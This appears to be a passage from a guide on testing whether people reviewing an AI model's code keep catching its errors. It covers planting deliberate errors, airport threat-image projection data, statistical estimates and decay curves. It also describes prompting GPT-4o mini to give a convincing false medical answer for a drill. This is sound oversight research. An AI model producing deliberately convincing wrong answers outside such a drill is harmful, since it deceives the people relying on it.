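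Staff can edit the AI's output by hand or instruct the model to make a mistake. Hunter and colleagues demonstrated the second method with a question about a heart condition, which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini normally answered correctly. When they told the model to give a false answer with as convincing an explanation as possible, it named the wrong condition and gave a plausible reason. Instructing the model takes little effort, but an error designed to convince may be harder to catch than the model's ordinary mistakes.

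Missing a planted error doesn't prove that someone relies on AI too much in Hunter and colleagues' sense, because the person might have done no better alone. A medical student who doesn't know the heart condition would get the question wrong with or without the AI. Hunter and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, a trial to compare performance with and without AI. At least about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work without AI and another with it. A third would use AI with one or two planted mistakes, then get feedback on their performance. An optional fourth group would get the same mistakes without the feedback. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether the feedback changed people's behaviour or whether encountering the mistakes was enough.

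The trial tests whether drills improve oversight. In Hunter and colleagues' scheme, anyone who fails a drill is told immediately, which is reasonable for training. But the next drill then tests someone who has just been warned, so a series of such drills can't show how oversight would have declined without them.

### Preparing the planted errors

The company should again start with real errors that got past its own checks. Researchers have used real defects this way to study software inspection. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how Briand and colleagues drew on two experiments in which professionals inspected four requirements documents. Each document contained 15 to 29 defects that had been made while writing it or detected in later phases of development. The defects were put back into the documents before the experiments, so the researchers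 knew how many there were to find.

An old error also has to look like part of the model's current work. The designer adapts it to the current code, gives it a normal description and makes sure it passes the automated tests. It should be about as long as the model's other changes and appear in the sort of file where the model makes such mistakes. The designer then calibrates the error on fresh reviewers, just as with a single late failure.

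Each planted error needs a corrected twin, the same change without the bug. Half the reviewers get the version with the bug and half get the twin. The twins measure the false-alarm rate on changes that experts have verified, and they also show whether the planting is noticeable. If reviewers flag 12% of the twins but only 4% of the model's ordinary correct changes, something about the adapted changes probably looks odd. The hit rate on planted errors would then be too high, because reviewers would be catching some of them for the wrong reason.

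In the ten-day example, the designer could prepare 16 pairs. Each reviewer gets the wrong version from eight pairs and the correct version from the other eight. The designer divides the 400 changes into eight blocks of 50 and puts one wrong version and one correct version at random positions in each block. With 40 reviewers, this gives 40 answers about wrong changes per block. The designer rotates the errors so that each appears about equally often in every block. If the hit rate then falls from 75% in the first block to 50% in the last, harder errors in later blocks can't be the reason.

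Random positions matter because reviewers would soon learn a fixed timetable, such as one error every morning. Planting one error per block still makes the gaps somewhat regular, since they can never exceed 98 changes. Giving every change an independent 2% chance of containing a planted error would be less predictable, but about 13% of reviewers would get none in their first 100 changes, and the early part of the curve would be based on fewer answers.

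For measurement, it is best to show the reviewer the results only after the ten days are over. In the coding-agent experiment described earlier, participants fixed more silent failures after seeing how they had done, so daily results could hide a decline. The company still has to remove planted errors from live work before they cause harm, but it can do so without telling the reviewer.

Revealing a planted error only to the people who catch it can also mislead them. In the mammography study, a radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report on a planted case learned that it was planted. A code reviewer who got that message eight times and never found a natural error might conclude that the model makes no mistakes. The planted errors would then keep the reviewer watching for tests while increasing their trust in the model.

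### Planted errors can outnumber natural ones

The main weakness of the method is that planting can make errors far more common than they naturally are. Suppose that one change in 1,000 is naturally wrong and the company plants errors in 2% of changes. Out of 1,000 changes, reviewers would then encounter 20 planted errors and about one natural error, rather than about one error.

Planting fewer errors reduces this distortion but also reduces the amount of data:

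| Changes with a planted error | Errors per 1,000 changes | Planted share of all errors | Planted errors that 40 reviewers meet in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 6 | 83% | 8 |
| 2% | 21 | 95% | 32 |

Planting errors in 2% of changes could distort the results greatly. Players of the mobile game described earlier did far worse on items rarer than 0.15% than on items more common than 1%, and the planted errors would move the error rate from the first range to the second. If code review worked the same way, the company could record a high and steady hit rate on planted errors while reviewers in ordinary work missed most of the natural ones. Planted errors also make the model look worse than it is, so reviewers may never come to trust it as much as they otherwise would.

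A company can look for this distortion by planting errors at different rates for different groups of reviewers. Suppose that on the tenth day, reviewers catch 70% of planted errors when the planting rate is 2%, and 60% when it is 0.5%. Reviewers evidently do better when there are more errors to find, so the hit rate with no planted errors is probably below 60%. It would be about 57% if the hit rate changes in a straight line with the total error rate, and about 46% if it drops by the same amount each time the total error rate halves. Adding a group with a planting rate of 0.1% would help to choose between these estimates, but its 40 reviewers would see only 16 planted errors between them in ten days.

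The better remedy is to keep one group free of planted errors until the late failure. The late group in the three-group schedule already does this, so the company needs only 40 more reviewers, who get planted errors throughout. Both groups see the same faulty change as their 380th item. That change must be new to every reviewer, and the group with planted errors shouldn't get a planted error just before it.

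Suppose fresh reviewers catch this error 75% of the time. On the tenth day, 28 of the 40 reviewers who have met planted errors catch it (70%), but only 16 of the 40 who haven't (40%). The curve from planted errors would then seriously understate the decline in ordinary work. The second group may have done worse because errors were rare, because they trusted the model more, or because they had never seen it fail before. The company can't rely on the curve, whichever of these explains the gap.

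If the two groups do about equally well, the curve from planted errors is more believable. It can then fill in the days that the single late failure doesn't cover, although the groups might still have differed in the middle of the test.

The company does not need to correct for the planting rate if it plans to keep planting errors at the same rate permanently, as many airports do with threat images. Planted errors are then part of reviewers' ordinary work, so the test measures their performance under the conditions they will face. The company still needs to know whether reviewers catch natural errors as often as planted ones.

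### Estimating how many natural errors got through

Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors nobody caught. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives the standard formula, the Mills model, which works like estimating the number of fish in a lake by releasing some marked ones and seeing how many turn up in the catch:

N = S × n / v

Here N is the estimated number of natural errors, S is the number of planted errors, and n and v are the numbers of natural and planted errors caught. Suppose 40 reviewers check 16,000 changes in ten days, and each meets one planted error. Together they catch nine natural errors and 24 of the 40 planted ones, or 60% of those planted. If the same rate applies to natural errors, there were 40 × 9 / 24 = 15 of them, and the reviewers missed six.

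The estimate is very uncertain with numbers this small. Even if we knew that reviewers catch exactly 60% of natural errors, nine catches would be compatible with anything from 10 to 23 natural errors at the 95% level. The hit rate is also uncertain, which widens the range further.

If oversight declines during the test, the company should estimate the number of natural errors separately for each period. Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors and three natural errors in the first week, then 9 of 20 planted errors and six natural errors in the second. The first week then had about four natural errors (3 / 0.75) and the second about 13 (6 / 0.45), for a total of about 17. Pooling the two weeks would give an estimate of 15 (9 / 0.6). Most of the uncaught errors would come from the second week, even though reviewers caught more natural errors that week.

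The calculation works only if planted and natural errors are equally easy to catch. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), a paper on testing computer vision systems, points out that this is hard to ensure when the software and its inputs are complex. Getting it wrong can distort the estimate more than the small numbers do. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors and nine natural ones, the calculation implies that they missed six natural errors. But if they catch only 30% of natural errors, nine catches imply that they missed 21.

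Errors from the company's records may be unusually easy to catch, because the records include only errors that somebody eventually found. Errors that a person or a model invents for the test could be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. So the company has to test the assumption that planted errors are as hard to catch as natural ones, using natural errors from the same period, including ones that got past oversight.

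### Testing whether planted errors are as easy to catch

Experts could recheck a random sample of the approved changes, but with six uncaught errors in about 16,000 changes, a sample of 1,000 would contain only 0.4 errors on average. It is more practical to wait for errors to surface in use and then look up who approved each change and when. If six natural errors surface in the following months, reviewers caught 9 of 15, or 60%, which matches the estimate from the planted errors. If 21 surface, they caught only 9 of 30, or 30%. Since some errors never surface, the true hit rate on natural errors is probably lower than this method's estimate.

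The company can then give fresh reviewers a mix of planted errors, natural errors and correct changes, all unlabeled. The natural errors should include those that surfaced later as well as those that reviewers caught, because the caught ones are probably easier to spot. If fresh reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and 30% of the natural ones, the planted errors are too easy. The company can replace them with harder ones in the next test and raise its estimate of how many errors got through in this one.

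A second group of reviewers offers another way to estimate the number of natural errors, without assuming that they resemble the planted ones. In this method, known as capture-recapture, both groups check the same changes independently. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that it requires three counts: the errors that only the first inspector found, those that only the second found and those that both found. A large overlap suggests that few errors remain. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* gives a version known as the Chapman estimate:

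N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors that each group caught, and m is the number that both caught. If the first group catches nine natural errors and the second catches eight, with five caught by both, the estimate is 10 × 9 / 6 − 1 = 14. This is close to the estimate of 15 from planted errors, which supports both methods.

The two estimates can also be wrong together, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose both groups catch the same nine obvious natural errors and miss the same 20 subtle ones. Their catches overlap completely, so the Chapman estimate is nine errors instead of 29. Planted errors of ordinary difficulty wouldn't reveal the subtle ones either.

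Because the company knows how many errors it planted, they can at least show whether the two-group estimate tends to be too low. Suppose the first group catches 24 of the 40, the second catches 22, and 16 of these are caught by both. The Chapman estimate is 25 × 23 / 17 − 1, or about 33, which is 7 too low. If a similar shortfall recurs in later tests, the two groups are probably missing many of the same errors, and the company should treat the estimate for natural errors as a minimum.

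## How airports plant threat images, and what their data show

Airports have planted images of fictional threats in screeners' ordinary work for at least two decades. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. By comparison, the code reviewers would see 320 planted errors between them. The airport data help show how many planted errors a useful score requires, and whether people who catch planted threats also catch real ones.

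### What happens at the X-ray machine

Threat image projection (TIP) software uses a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. A screener logs in under a personal ID and inspects passengers' bags as usual. In 1% to 4% of bags, the software picks an image at random and merges it into the bag's X-ray, so that the item appears to be inside.

A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the software inserted it. If it did, the screener inspects the image of the bag again with the fictional threat removed. If it didn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. Screeners also get a message when they miss a fictional threat. The system stores each result as a hit or a miss, and airports often calculate each screener's hit rate every six months. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose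 rate is too low must take extra training and pass an image test before they can screen bags again.

Cabin screeners sit beside the machine and can see the bags going in, so the software has to add images of threats to the scans of real bags. Screeners of checked luggage often work in a separate room, so the software can show them a ready-made image of a whole bag, which experts have checked beforehand. It can also mix in images of bags known to be harmless.

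European Union rules from 2015 cover much of this. Threats must appear in varying positions, and the screener must get no hint of one until the message appears. The system has to keep individual results for at least 12 months. With ready-made pictures, a screener shouldn't normally see the same one twice within 12 months. For on-the-job training with TIP, the library needs at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different items. (The European Union has since amended its rules on certifying screeners, so these figures describe the 2015 text.)

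The same rules cover software that clears simple, harmless-looking bags before anyone sees them. The software must never clear a bag with a projected threat, so every planted threat reaches a person. It could still wrongly clear a real threat, so the TIP hit rate measures the screener and not the whole checkpoint. Similarly, a company that runs automated tests or an AI reviewer before its human reviewers can plant errors after those checks to measure only the people, or before them to measure the whole process.

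### Keeping screeners alert and measuring them

According to the US Government Accountability Office's *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses threat image projection (TIP) both to keep screeners attentive and to monitor how well they identify prohibited items. As with planted code errors, the first aim interferes with the second, because the hit rate measures how well screeners perform with TIP, not without it.

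Screeners who are told immediately that the software didn't insert a threat may assume that the bag is safe, when they should be more worried because the object that looks like a weapon is really in the bag. Airports guard against this mistake by requiring a search. In code review, a reviewer who flags a suspicious line and then reads "this was not a planted error" might similarly withdraw the flag. If the company wants to give feedback on planted errors, it should wait until someone has investigated the flag.

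Updating the library also improves training but makes hit rates harder to compare over time. TSA staff use TIP results to find images that nearly everyone catches, and may replace them with harder ones. Suppose half the images in a library are easy, with a hit rate of 95%, and half are hard, with a hit rate of 75%. The overall rate is 85%. If hard images then replace easy ones in a fifth of the library, the overall rate drops to 81%. Someone looking only at that rate would think oversight had declined, even though the screeners are as good as before.

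A company that plants errors for months will face the same problem. It can test how hard each new error is to catch on fresh reviewers, and keep the mix of difficulty constant. Reusing some old errors would also make results comparable across months, as long as no reviewer gets the same one twice.

### How many planted threats a score needs

A screener who catches 80 of 100 planted threats could have a true hit rate from 71% to 87%. Screeners also get easier or harder images by chance. One may get a gun lying flat in a half-empty bag, while another gets a bomb under a laptop. A supervisor who compares two scores needs to know how much of the difference is due to chance.

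Psychologists call this reliability and define it as the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from true differences between them. At a reliability of 0.7, 70% of the variation is real and 30% is error. Buser and colleagues give 0.7 as the usual minimum for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

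*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), the first study of TIP's reliability, compared each person's hit rate on even days with their rate on odd days. Among 333 cabin screeners, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. Among 74 screeners of checked luggage, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. The cabin images were so easy that almost everyone scored near the top, which left little difference between screeners to measure. The luggage screeners saw harder images, and each bomb always appeared in the same place in the same bag, so luck affected their scores less.

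Hofer and Schwaninger counted months and not images, so they couldn't work out how many images a reliable score takes. Buser and colleagues did. They put each screener's planted threats in order of time, paired neighbouring ones, and randomly sent one of each pair to each half of the data. They then correlated the two hit rates across screeners and repeated the process 10,000 times. Since each half has only half the images, this correlation understates the reliability of the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

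r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original score, k is how many times as many images the new score has, and r₂ is the new reliability. The formula matched the measured reliabilities closely, so it can also predict how many images an airport needs. Solving for k gives:

k = r₂ × (1 − r₁) / (r₁ × (1 − r₂))

Suppose 100 planted threats per screener give a reliability of 0.7. To reach 0.8, the airport needs to multiply that number by k = 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.7 × 0.2), or 1.71, which gives about 171 threats per screener. Reaching 0.9 takes about 386.

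At the airport, 100 was roughly right at first, but the number rose as screeners improved:

| Reliability | Planted threats needed per screener, first half-year | Planted threats needed per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

Screeners encountered an average of 345 planted threats per half-year, but many encountered far fewer. In the last half-year, when more of them worked part-time in other areas or on systems outside the study, 82% encountered fewer than the 324 needed for a reliability of 0.8, and nobody reached 728. A supervisor who used those scores to choose people for retraining would often have picked the wrong ones.

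Measurement error in the scores shrank over the four years, but the true differences between screeners shrank faster as the average hit rate passed about 90%. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average gets that high.

In the ten-day test, each reviewer meets eight planted errors. If the differences between reviewers, relative to the luck in each result, are about as large as those between screeners, the formula gives a reliability of only 0.16 for a score based on eight errors. The company can still pool 40 reviewers to plot the decay curve, because the curve describes the group, but eight results per reviewer are too few to judge which reviewers are careless.

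### Checking TIP against real threats

A score can be reliable without measuring the right thing. Screeners might be consistently good at spotting fictional images but poor at spotting real weapons. To check, Buser and colleagues used the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the 1,184 attempts with items hidden in cabin bags.

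For each test, the researchers averaged the screener's TIP results over the six months on either side. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation above average had almost 1.5 times the odds of catching the item. If an average screener catches 79% of items, a screener one standard deviation above average would catch roughly 85%, and one a standard deviation below about 72%. A 2017 comparison by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another, so this is the best evidence yet that TIP scores are related to real detection.

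The difficulty of the test mattered more than the screener's TIP score. In the fitted model, a screener with an average TIP score at one of the checkpoints would catch a gun in 82% of the easiest tests, 61% of the middle group and 35% of the hardest. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the airport's staff reviewed the difficulty ratings after they knew the result and may have judged an item harder because someone had missed it.

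TIP hit rates were also higher than the hit rate in covert tests, so a screener who scores 90% on TIP probably catches fewer than 90% of real threats. The score is more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating how many weapons get through.

A test of declining oversight has to compare the same people over time, which is harder. The rise in TIP scores could mean that screeners improved or that they had come to know the images, and Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, which showed each item from four angles, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Someone who worked there throughout would have been shown about 2,760 planted threats, which must have included many of the same items repeatedly.

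The same effect could hide a decline in code review. Suppose reviewers catch 75% of planted errors in both the first month and the sixth, but the number they catch in covert tests falls from 30 of 40 to 18 of 40. They have probably learned to recognise the planted errors and are checking everything else less carefully. A company therefore needs to run covert tests at the start and end of the period, not just once to check that the planted errors work.

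### Images that look artificial

Screeners could also do well on TIP by spotting signs that software had edited the image. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 TIP images from a European airport. They found visible artefacts in 24% of the images, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or one tilted at an odd angle to everything around it. They judged 26% to show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In total, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems.

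Only 8% of the threats the software placed inside bags looked unrealistic in either way, compared with 65% of those it placed among loose items in a tray. A tray has few places to hide a weapon, and the screener can easily see how its contents should lie.

*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) later tested whether these flaws make threats easier to find. The researchers had 83 other screeners inspect sets of the same 600 images, each with and without its fictional threat. Threats at odd angles were easier to detect, but threats in impossible positions were not. The researchers suggest that a tilted object draws attention before a screener recognizes it, whereas a screener has to find the bomb before noticing that it passes through a shoe.

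The tilted images inflated the hit rate only slightly. Without the artefact, screeners would miss the threats in those images about 6.5 percentage points more often. Since about one image in six had it, the airport's overall miss rate would rise by 1.1 points, from 11.7% to 12.8%. Simple bags inflated the hit rate much more, as it was about 10 points lower when the researchers left them out. A real attacker would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so TIP overstates screeners' performance mainly by placing threats in simple bags.

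These estimates rely on a statistical model of existing images. Tilted threats and simple bags tend to occur together in those images, so the split between the two effects is less certain than it appears from the figures. A quarter of the images contained a threat, a far higher share than at an airport. Still, the pattern is a useful warning for anyone who plants errors in code. A company might spend weeks making planted changes match the model's style but put most of the errors in short, simple changes, where reviewers will find them anyway. It should first check that planted errors appear in long, complicated changes about as often as natural errors do.

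### The missing false alarms

For cabin bags, TIP records hits and misses but no proper false-alarm rate. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the system only counted how many bags without a planted image screeners rejected, including those they rightly rejected for a large bottle or a packed laptop.

In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin study, individual screeners raised alarms on anywhere from 0% to 19% of ordinary bags, so a high hit rate may partly reflect a readiness to reject bags. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP scores, which gives them a reason to press the button more often whether or not they can see a threat. The harmless pictures in checked-luggage screening provide a false-alarm rate, as the corrected twins do in code review.

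Even when we know both rates, d′ can mislead in X-ray search, because the evidence varies more among bags with a threat than among harmless ones. Buser cites several studies that found this difference. It probably arises because some threats are obvious and others are almost invisible. If we plot z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) as people become more willing to flag, the points lie on a line. Its slope is the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with a threat, about 0.6 in these studies. The measure d_a, whose formula appeared with the hour-long screening experiment, accounts for this slope.

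An example shows why this matters when errors become rarer. Suppose screeners catch 90% of threats and wrongly flag 20% of harmless bags when threats are common. When threats are rare, they catch 79% and wrongly flag 5%. The results then look like this:

| Threats | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | d_a with a slope of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | 2.17 |
| Rare | 79% | 5% | 2.45 | 2.17 |

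When measured by d′, screeners' ability to tell threats from harmless items appeared to improve as threats became rare. The d_a measure showed no change in ability, only more reluctance to flag items, as most experiments on rare targets have found. In a test of oversight, an artificial rise in d′ could also hide a real loss of sensitivity.

Code errors also range from glaring to nearly invisible, so a slope below 1 is likely in code review too. A company can estimate the slope by planting errors at different rates for two groups of reviewers. If the groups produced the two rows above, the slope would be the difference in z(hit rate) divided by the difference in z(false-alarm rate), or (1.28 − 0.81) / (1.64 − 0.84) = 0.59. This works only if both groups are equally able to recognise errors, and with a few hundred planted errors the estimate will be rough. The company should therefore calculate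 d_a with several slopes to see whether the conclusion changes.

### Lost records and testers whom everyone knew

GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no TIP results in the 2013 fiscal year. At some airports, TIP was off for long periods because new X-ray machines had incompatible software. Some older machines couldn't upload results automatically, and staff hadn't sent them in by hand. The TSA had no process for checking that every airport had reported, and it hadn't used the results to look for national trends. GAO now lists its recommendation that the TSA collect complete data as implemented.

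These gaps could bias a decay curve. If busy teams stop sending in results, and busy reviewers miss more errors, the remaining data will make oversight look steadier than it is. A company should log every planted error when inserting it, so that a missing result is easy to spot.

The TSA also had trouble with its covert tests. In 2015 it paid a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. The contractor's results differed from the local testers' at most of these airports, and screeners did worse overall against the contractor. TSA officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. Staff at 7 of the 10 airports that GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise, and one smaller airport had resorted to using new employees, the National Guard and the FBI as testers. The gap narrowed during six more months of contractor tests. Officials attributed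 this to better communication with the airports.

The scores are classified, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference was. But the problem would be worse in a software company, where reviewers often know who wrote each change and can ask a colleague about it. If the security team always runs the tests, a change from that team will get unusual attention. The faulty change should arrive under the AI model's name, through its normal channel, and only a few people should know about it. Running some of the tests through an outside firm would show whether the secret has leaked.

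### From bags to AI output

The planting rate is the easiest part to copy. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study aimed for 2.9%, close to the 2% in the code example. But similar rates can yield results at very different speeds. At 2.9%, a screener who checks five bags a minute sees 100 planted threats in about 3,450 bags, or 11.5 hours at the screen. At 2%, a reviewer who checks 40 code changes a day needs 5,000 changes, or 125 working days, to see 100 planted errors.

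Each planted error also takes longer to review than a fictional threat, which takes a screener a few seconds, plus a few more to inspect the bag again without it. If a code review takes 12 minutes, 100 planted errors take 20 hours of each reviewer's time, not counting reviews of the correct versions. Most companies will therefore be able to measure only groups of reviewers, not individuals, and will take weeks rather than hours to detect a decline.

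Covert tests carry over well from airports to AI oversight if the faulty change goes through the whole process: the automated tests, the AI reviewer, the human reviewer and anyone who approves the release. The company would run the test on a copy of the system, or block the change at the last step, so that the error never reaches customers. It can then see whether anyone raised a flag and whether anyone acted on it.

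The image library is the hardest part to transfer. A gun is prohibited in any bag, so software can insert the same image of one into thousands of bags. New weapons appear, but guns, knives and bombs remain the main categories. Whether a line of code is wrong, however, depends on what the program is supposed to do. The "less than or equal to" that merged back-to-back classes would be correct in a function meant to join them. Errors in AI-written text also depend on context, since a dose that is safe for one patient may be dangerous for another. Someone has to fit each planted error to its surroundings and confirm that it is wrong there, so most companies could not build a library of 1,000 reusable errors.

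There is also no agreed list of the errors an AI model can make. An airport can check that its library covers the main categories of prohibited item, but a company can only plant the kinds of error it already knows about. If an updated model begins to misread customers' instructions in a new way, the hit rate on last year's bugs won't measure whether reviewers notice. The company should add new kinds of error to the library as they surface and report the hit rate for each kind separately, because a good score on familiar bugs could otherwise hide a poor score on new ones.

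## Estimating how fast oversight declines

An airport can test the same screener with many planted threats, but a first failure gives only one result per person, so the precision of the decay curve depends on how many people take part.

### How many reviewers each group needs

*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) reports a half-hour experiment in which more people caught an early failure than a late one, on a simple task and on a complex task combined with other work. When people had only the complex task to do, they caught both failures equally often. Small groups can produce mixed results like these by chance, so a designer should work out the group size before recruiting anyone.

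The size depends on the smallest fall in the hit rate that the company wants to detect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and aim for an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. That second figure is the test's power. For two groups of equal size, the *Two Proportions Sample Size Calculator* uses a formula from a 1981 statistics textbook:

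n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p₁ and p₂ are the expected hit rates, and p̄ is their average. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 50%, the two terms in the square brackets are 1.32 and 0.54. Their sum squared is 3.46, and dividing by 0.3² gives 38.5, so each group needs 39 people. Smaller falls take far more:

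| Hit rate falls from 80% to | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 40% | 23 |
| 50% | 39 |
| 60% | 82 |
| 70% | 294 |

The table *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, from the Cambridge research unit MRC CBU, gives a sample size one person larger in each case. UVA StatLab's *2 Proportion tests* shows how to do the calculation in the programming language R.

With groups of 40, as in the running example, the test can therefore detect a fall of about 30 points. Detecting a fall of 10 points would take 882 people across three groups, which few companies could spare. Yet a 10-point fall would let 25 more errors through in the earlier example of a company with 250 wrong changes.

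The company should recruit more than the minimum of 39 reviewers per group, because some may leave. If it expects to lose 15%, it needs to recruit 46 per group. If it wants to compare all three pairs of groups, rather than only early with late, it can test each pair at a third of the 5% significance level, which raises the minimum to 52 per group.

The formula also assumes that people's results are independent (NIVEDI, *Sample Size Calculator*). If the company puts whole teams of five in the same group and teammates' results have a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many people, or 55 per group. Splitting each team across the three groups avoids most of this increase.

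Comparing two declines takes even more reviewers. Suppose the hit rate falls from 80% to 50% among reviewers who have other work to do and stays at 80% among those who don't. Showing that the two declines differ takes about 64 reviewers in each of four groups, or 256 in total, compared with 78 to show the first decline alone.

### Invented results for the running example

The following results are invented. Suppose that 32, 24 and 20 of the 40 reviewers in each group catch the error:

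| Group | Position of the error | Caught | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20th change | 32 of 40 | 80% | 64% to 91% |
| Middle | 180th change | 24 of 40 | 60% | 43% to 75% |
| Late | 380th change | 20 of 40 | 50% | 34% to 66% |

The hit rate falls by 30 percentage points from the early group to the late one. The uncertainty in that difference comes from its standard error:

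√(0.8 × 0.2 / 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.101

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 20 points either way, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 10 to 50 points. The company can be fairly confident that detection fell, but it can't tell whether the fall was modest or severe.

We know even less about when the fall happened. The estimated fall is 20 points between the early and middle groups (interval from just above 0 to 40) and 10 points between the middle and late groups (interval from −12 to 32). The hit rate may therefore have kept falling after day five, levelled off or recovered slightly.

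The company also needs to know whether reviewers became less able to recognise errors or less willing to flag them. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) had to make a similar distinction with only one trial per person, because an unexpected object can surprise someone only once. They tested 25,000 people online and pooled the answers as if they came from a single "super subject". Some people were shown no unexpected object but were still asked whether they had noticed one, which gave a false-alarm rate. In the fifth experiment, 71% of people who were shown an object reported it, and 7% of the others reported one that wasn't there. That gives a d′ (sensitivity) of about 2.0 and a c (response bias) of 0.45, so as a group people were reluctant to say they had seen something.

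In code review, the false-alarm rate can already be measured from how often reviewers flag correct changes. If they flag 10% of correct changes on both the first day and the tenth, d′ dropped from 2.1 to 1.3 as the hit rate fell from 80% to 50%. If they flag only 2% on the tenth day, d′ is almost unchanged.

A result between these two would be hard to interpret. If false alarms fall to 4%, d′ drops by about 0.4, but with 40 people per group the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 1.0 to a gain of 0.2. A test large enough to detect a fall in the hit rate may therefore be too small to show why it fell. Pooling data from people who set different criteria also tends to make the group's sensitivity look lower than it is, as Nartker and colleagues note.

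Their follow-up question is also worth copying. In the first experiment, 107 of 374 people said they had noticed nothing unusual, but 64% of those 107 then correctly guessed which side of the screen the extra line had been on. After the code-review test, the designer could show each person who missed the error both the wrong line and a corrected one, and ask which they had approved. If they choose correctly more often than chance, some of them read the line without recognising the mistake.

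### Fitting a decay curve

A simple decay curve assumes that the hit rate starts high, falls quickly at first, and then levels off:

hit rate = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/τ)

Here n is the position of the error, and τ (the Greek letter tau) sets the speed of the decline. After τ changes, the gap between the hit rate and the floor has shrunk to 37% of its original size. With a start of 0.85, a floor of 0.45 and a τ of 200, the curve gives:

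- 0.45 + 0.40 × e^(−0.1) = 81% at the 20th change
- 0.45 + 0.40 × e^(−0.9) = 61% at the 180th
- 0.45 + 0.40 × e^(−1.9) = 51% at the 380th

These are very close to the invented results. If the curve were right, half the eventual decline would happen within 139 changes, or three and a half days.

The close fit is weak evidence for the curve, though. It has three adjustable numbers and there are only three results, so it can pass exactly through many different sets of results and leave nothing to check it against. The estimates are also very sensitive to luck. The next table shows what happens if the early and late results stay the same but two more or two fewer people in the middle group catch the error:

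| Caught in the middle group | Start | Floor | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 of 40 | 87% | 49% | 95 changes |
| 24 of 40 | 84% | 44% | 193 changes |
| 26 of 40 | 82% | −3% | about 800 changes |

A difference of two people could easily arise by chance, yet it can halve or quadruple τ. In the last row, the floor is below zero, which is impossible for a hit rate. The data there are close to a straight line, so they contain almost no information about where the decline would stop.

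Extrapolating to a year is even less reliable, because ten days of data aren't enough to show which kind of curve is right. A reviewer who checks 40 changes a day for 250 working days sees 10,000 changes, about 26 times as many as the late group saw before the error. By then, the curve with a floor of 0.45 gives a hit rate of 45%. Suppose instead that the hit rate falls by the same amount each time the number of changes doubles. A curve of that kind through the early and late results gives 58% for the middle group, which is within one person of the invented result, but only 17% after a year.

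Testing more positions would help the designer see where the curve fits badly. *Memory precision for salient distractors decreases with learned suppression*, an experiment on visual attention, randomly assigned 320 students to eight groups of 40. Each group first saw an unusual display at a different point in a series of 30 trials. Using eight positions here would give five more results than the three numbers being fitted, so the designer could check the curve against the data.

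A company with only 120 reviewers could use eight groups of 15. Each group's hit rate would be very uncertain, and comparing only the first and last groups would waste most of the data, so the analysis should fit one curve to all eight. Estimating the floor requires some groups to meet the error long after the decline has slowed. With a τ of 200, that means at the 600th change or later, when 5% or less of the original gap between the hit rate and the floor remains. The calibration trial on fresh reviewers can help estimate the starting hit rate if the calculation includes the trial's uncertainty.

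The company should use the curve to describe only the ten days it tested. To make a claim about a year, it would have to test people who have worked with the model for a year.

### Modelling repeated planted errors

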